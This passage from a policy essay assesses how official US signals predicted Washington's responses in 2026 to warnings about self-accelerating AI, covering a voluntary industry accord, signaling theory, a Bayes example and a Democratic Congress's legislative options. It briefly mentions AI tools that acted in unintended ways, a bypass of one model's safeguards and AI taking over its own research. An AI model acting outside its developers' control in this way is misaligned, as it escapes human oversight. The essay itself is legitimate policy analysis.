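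Basu interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of alarming safety failures. On this view, the accord lets Trump appear to act while avoiding Amodei's question. Sacks's announcement that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety supports this view, since he spoke as if the matter were settled. Congress may also feel less pressure to legislate while it waits to see how the voluntary system works.

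Others saw the accord as a first step toward binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing whether to give the commitments legal force, a possibility the signatories had left open. Voluntary measures can make a later law easier to pass. Once the companies have auditors and board committees, a law requiring them adds little cost, and companies that keep their promises have a reason to want their rivals bound too. The December deadlines also show that officials did not drop the accord after the ceremony.

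The second view is plausible for audits, but the accord is a poor basis for a slowdown. If Congress made the whole accord mandatory, the companies would have to monitor their models and pay outsiders to check the monitoring. As long as the AI did not hack anyone, they could still let it take over more of their research each month.

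## How well the signals predicted what Washington did

Washington continued as before after both of 2026's warnings about self-accelerating AI, although the Commerce Department briefly restricted two models over a different danger. Someone who had followed every official signal since November 2024 could have predicted some of this, but the rest would have surprised them.

The table compares ten signals with those events. The cost to reverse a signal is the money or power officials would have lost, or the embarrassment they would have suffered, by changing course. The predicted response is what someone who took the signal seriously would have expected after a warning.

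| Signal | Cost to reverse | Response it predicted | Fit with June 2026 | Fit with September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for an AGI program, November 2024 | None | Speed up | Poor: Congress had funded no such program | Poor: still no program |
| Trump's order on AI dominance, January 2025 | Low: a new order could replace it | Speed up or carry on | Good on Anthropic's warning, poor on the order against its models | Good: Trump refused to slow down |
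| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Low | Carry on, and distrust companies that ask for rules | Mixed: no action on the warning, but a new review of frontier models | Good: Vance suspected a Trojan horse |
| New name for the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Low | Carry on, with less interest in safety | Poor: officials wanted earlier access to models | Good on the slowdown, poor on the accord's audits |
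| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Low for most of it | Carry on, with voluntary tests | Good on the review, poor on the order against Anthropic's models | Good: voluntary measures and no limit on speed |
| Campaign against state AI laws, from July 2025 | Moderate: Trump had fought his own party over it | Carry on, with few rules | Mixed: a voluntary review, then a compulsory order | Good: no binding rules |
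| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Moderate: a reversal would anger Xi and Nvidia | Carry on, without an all-out race to AGI | Good on the warning, poor on the order, which cut off allies | Good |
| Ban on Anthropic, February 2026 | High: Hegseth would have let a supplier overrule him | Restrict a particular company | Good on the order | Poor: no company faced restrictions |
| Canceled signing of the review order, May 21, 2026 | Low | Carry on, without a review | Poor: Trump signed a similar order 12 days later | Good on the slowdown, poor on the audits |
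| Signed review order, June 2, 2026 | Low | Carry on, with voluntary checks | Poor: a compulsory order followed within ten days | Good: the accord was voluntary too |

### Hits and misses

None of the ten signals pointed to a general slowdown in AI development, and no slowdown occurred. This is only weak evidence that the signals were predictive, because no American government had ever slowed AI development generally. Someone unaware of signals such as the Paris speech could have made the same forecast by assuming that nothing would change.

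The signals were more useful for predicting the reason officials would give. When a columnist asked Vance about a pause in May 2025, he worried that China might not stop. Sixteen months later Trump, Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson all brought up China when the companies asked for a slowdown.

The review of new models, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the accord all involved officials in the companies' work more than their speeches had suggested. The review was the least surprising, since the action plan had already called for voluntary tests, and the order was the most surprising. The order's nearest precedent was the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, which had shown that officials would use an existing law against a single American developer. At the time of the ban they thought the company was too cautious, whereas at the time of the June order they thought its safeguards were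 too weak.

A government that wants to beat China may also want to decide who can use the winning model. Most of the wrong predictions came from overlooking this. It was easy to read "dominance" as a promise to leave American companies alone, especially because Vance and Lutnick also attacked regulation when they talked about dominance.

The ban on Anthropic, probably the hardest signal to reverse, was the best guide to the June order and one of the worst guides to what happened in September. There are so few cases that judging one or two cells of the table differently would change how the signals that were hard to reverse compare with those that were easy to reverse. Anyone filling in the table in December 2026 knows how things turned out, and may therefore credit a vague signal with predicting what happened.

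### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists have long studied when to believe what governments say, mostly in connection with war. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) analyzed two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a promise that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops. Sinking costs shows how much leaders care but doesn't change their later choice, because the money is gone whatever they do next. Tying their hands does change that choice, because they would be punished at home for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then backing down.

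By this reasoning, Trump's declarations constrain him only if someone would punish him for slowing AI down. Judging by September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters probably wouldn't. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an October poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

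Investors are more likely to react badly if Washington slows AI development. Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and that AI investments would not earn enough. A president who watches the stock market could see such a fall as a consequence of slowing down.

The government has spent little of its own money on frontier models. Companies pay for most of the data centers, which would keep much of their value during a slowdown because they could still run existing models for customers. The investment boom is therefore weak evidence of what Washington wants, though it gives many people a reason to lobby the government.

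*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that leaders avoid tying their hands. They prefer promises they can get out of, because a binding one might drag them into the wrong war. Trump's AI policy is similarly flexible, consisting largely of executive orders he can replace, reviews that companies may decline and an accord without penalties.

If Reiter is right, this flexibility doesn't show that Trump is insincere, since leaders who mean what they say also leave themselves a way out. But a forecaster who waits for an unbreakable commitment will probably never see one. Leaders can also quickly abandon a sincere posture once keeping it looks disastrous.

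### How statements mislead

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970, according to a profile by his colleague Jack Snyder (Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*), between signals that are easy to send and what he called indices, behavior that is too hard to fake or too much a part of whoever is doing it. Vance's Paris speech was an easy signal to send. Trump's decision to sell H200s while holding back Blackwells is closer to an index, because it showed how he weighed the American lead against other goals when he had to choose.

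Jervis also argued that decision-makers who receive signals tend to see what they expect to see. Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for safety rules may be an example, since he still held it when what they asked for would have cost them money. A forecaster who expected the administration to abandon safety could have made the same mistake by taking the AI Safety Institute's new name as proof and overlooking the testing that continued under it.

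Jervis also described a tendency to overestimate how far opponents intend harm and to underestimate how far they are reacting to one's own actions. This bias may affect how American officials think about China. They mostly assume that China would keep racing during an American pause. But some of China's effort may be a response to American chip controls and talk of dominance, in which case a real pause might change its plans. Jervis didn't think one-sided concessions were a simple solution, because real conflicts of interest often exist alongside the misperceptions.

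Sometimes a government has no single intention to detect. CSET warned that a government sending several signals at once may contradict itself. Platformer pointed out that in May 2026, some officials were phasing Anthropic's models out of the government while others were expanding agencies' access to them. Both groups were carrying out administration policy, so a forecast based on only one group's actions would have missed half of that policy.

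### How often governments keep their pledges

Research on election promises gives more reason to take politicians at their word. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that held executive office after the election at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges, in some cases well over 80%. In the United States, the president's party at least partly kept over 60% on average. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson) also found that parties in most countries act on most of their pledges.

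A rate of 60% would be a reason to take the dominance posture at face value, but little of the posture counts as a pledge. Thomson and colleagues include only commitments specific enough for researchers to check afterward. The 2024 Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI order qualifies, and Trump kept it on his first day in office. His promise to "sustain and enhance" American dominance is too vague to count, because he could claim to have kept it under almost any policy, including a joint slowdown that left China behind.

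The pledge studies may be more helpful for 2027. Parties that governed alone kept more of their promises than parties in coalitions, and the American figure was close to that of some coalition partners. A president facing an opposition Congress has to share more power, which makes it harder to pass new laws supporting dominance but does much less to stop him from refusing a slowdown.

### An illustrative calculation

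Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should change a forecast. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that Washington would press on after a strong warning, meaning that it would not slow AI development generally. Then an official gives a speech about dominance. Such a speech is 95% likely if Washington would press on. It is also 80% likely if Washington would not, because almost every government likes to talk about leading. The new probability that it would press on is

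(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

So the speech barely changes the forecast. Now suppose the forecaster sees a costly act instead, which is 60% likely if Washington would press on and 20% likely if it would not. The probability rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 75%.

How much a signal should change a forecast depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.2 for the speech and 3 for the act. A forecaster would need seven independent speeches like this one to learn as much as from the one act, and real speeches are not independent. When Vance repeated his Paris message in Washington five weeks later, his listeners learned almost nothing new about what he would do.

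The absence of a costly act is also evidence. With the same numbers, the chance of not seeing the act is 40% if Washington would press on and 80% if it would not, so its absence lowers the forecast chance that Washington would press on from 50% to 33%. Congress's failure to fund the commission's AGI program may be such evidence, although lawmakers could also have thought that companies were already spending enough.

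The arithmetic is easy, but people will disagree about the likelihoods. The H200 sales, for example, should lower the odds that Trump would press on regardless of the consequences, but only if he thought AGI might be near when he approved them.

### How far to trust this record

Nine of the ten signals come from one administration, often from the same few people, and there have been only two major warnings of self-accelerating AI. The record can't show how another president would react, or how Trump would react to a warning he believed. It also excludes anything officials did in secret.

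Both warnings came from companies that sell AI. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the first one. By late September, according to Basu, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this statement adds little to the evidence of danger. The companies' mixed motives also make it harder to interpret how officials responded in September. Officials may have doubted the danger or only the companies describing it, and they might have responded differently to the same claims from the National Security Agency (NSA).

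### Why the posture may hold

Proof of danger would not ease Trump's worry that China would catch up. An offer from Beijing to slow down as well might ease it. But Goldstein wrote in June that China had shown some interest in safeguards, largely as a way to reduce the American lead, and an official who agreed with Goldstein would probably treat such an offer as a trick.

The United States also has a lead in AI that it could lose. Snyder recounts that Jervis drew on experiments in which most people avoided risks when they could gain something but took them to prevent a loss. Jervis reasoned that in a nuclear standoff, the side defending what it already had would run more risk than the side trying to change the status quo. If the same holds for AI, officials who think the United States is already ahead will accept more danger to keep the lead than they would have accepted to gain it.

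Technology companies and their owners can also spend heavily to preserve the policy. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing a column by Platformer's Casey Newton, Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars during the 2026 election cycle. He and the industry's campaign groups got almost nothing for their money. But donors who can't win elections may still influence policy, as Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks did in May when they persuaded Trump to cancel the signing of his review order.

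The building boom is likely to continue as well. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected robust capital spending on AI in 2027. As companies build more, jobs and share prices depend more on further building.

Trump himself may be the biggest obstacle to a slowdown, because he would need a very good reason to pause a technology that he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats AI dominance as central to his legacy. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI.

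### Why it could break

In 2026, the administration quickly reversed its positions on the review order and the controls on Anthropic's models. Its policy can therefore change, but Trump never questioned the aim of staying ahead of China. A general slowdown would require him to question that aim or decide that slowing down served it.

So much depends on Trump personally that government policy could change if he changes his mind. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, took Trump's September remark about a "strong and smart" president to mean that he alone could keep AI safe. If he decides these questions alone, forecasting what the government will do mostly means forecasting his decisions and the influence of whoever spoke to him last. Both extremes become more likely, because he could order a slowdown that no committee would have approved or dismiss a warning that any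 committee would have taken seriously. Reversing himself might also be less politically risky for him than for most politicians, since he can't run for president again and most Republican voters already favor government tests of new models.

Officials also took dangers more seriously when someone other than the developer had evidence of them, as with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills and the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. By contrast, much of Anthropic's evidence on self-improvement came from its own records.

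The government may be well placed to collect evidence about self-acceleration if it tries. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic has embedded half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. If NSA staff found that a model could do most of an AI researcher's job, their colleagues could hardly dismiss the finding as marketing.

Even confirmed evidence might not lead to a slowdown. Sacks believed in the hacking danger and still fought the review in May. If intelligence showed that a Chinese laboratory had begun to accelerate, many officials would take it as a reason to speed up. If the evidence concerned one American company's model, officials would most likely restrict that model, because they have done so once before and it would not hold back the company's competitors. A general slowdown would probably need Chinese participation, or a president who had concluded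 that a lead is worthless if nobody can control the AI.

### A Democratic Congress in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. From January, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over its spending and block its nominees.

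The power to investigate may matter most for a warning of self-accelerating AI, because it would let House Democrats compel answers to questions like those they sent Anthropic in August. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways. As committee chairs, Democrats will be able to demand records and put executives under oath, as Representative Greg Casar has already proposed. They could find out how much of the research at each company is done by AI, which no federal agency is known to have asked.

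They are also preparing bills. According to AsiaOne, Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and the law to make clear that companies can be liable for harm their AI causes. Neither measure would slow development unless a model failed its evaluation or fear of lawsuits made companies more careful.

Two other proposals would go much further. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason wrote in its headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and wants the next Congress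 to make it a priority.

The narrower ban would target the danger Anthropic described in June, but its effect would depend on how Congress defined the term. If the law covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, companies could keep a few people in the process and let AI do nearly everything else. If it covered any AI that helps build better AI, it would outlaw the way Anthropic already writes most of its code. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because regulators could establish when a company started using a model more easily than how much the model contributed.

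Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a veto override. On the morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those seats, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in practice. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

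Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead add AI rules to routine bills that Congress must pass each year. Trump vetoed one such bill, the annual defense bill, in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a legal protection for online platforms, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day. But to override him again, Democrats would need many Republicans to want the defense bill more than they wanted to stop the AI rules.

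AI development could also slow for reasons unrelated to a warning. On election day, voters whose complaints were largely about electricity passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs note that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity, though companies could move some projects to other states or countries. Even so, local governments may restrict computing power in 2027 more than Washington has ever considered doing for safety.

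### What analysts forecast

Earlier forecasts of Washington's behavior have a mixed record. The scenario *AI 2027* correctly predicted that fear of China would discourage a slowdown. Platformer said in May that a moratorium on most state AI laws had become even less likely to pass, and Congress has not passed one. Frazier and Rozenshtein's forecast that measures would be purely voluntary held for only 17 days.

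Hashim has made the most specific forecast for 2027. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of the year that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, and because AI companies would tone down their opposition in case a Democrat becomes president. Mills also thinks that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's resistance.

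Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, is less hopeful in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026). She points out that both parties have a history of giving in to the technology industry's money and its warnings about the economy and national security. She expects the industry to use its resources to win Democrats back. Newton makes a similar comparison with social media, which Congress never meaningfully regulated after 2016.

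Hashim is probably right that a bill has become more likely, but his argument about Trump's signature is speculative. Three days after the election, Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, which suggests he doesn't blame AI policy for his losses. Mills's condition is more plausible, since this administration has acted against a model when officials faced a specific danger.

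A law like the one Hashim expects would also share a weakness with Trump's June review, because requiring approval before release doesn't limit how companies use their models internally. Congress would have to regulate internal use separately, and Trump would have to sign that law too.
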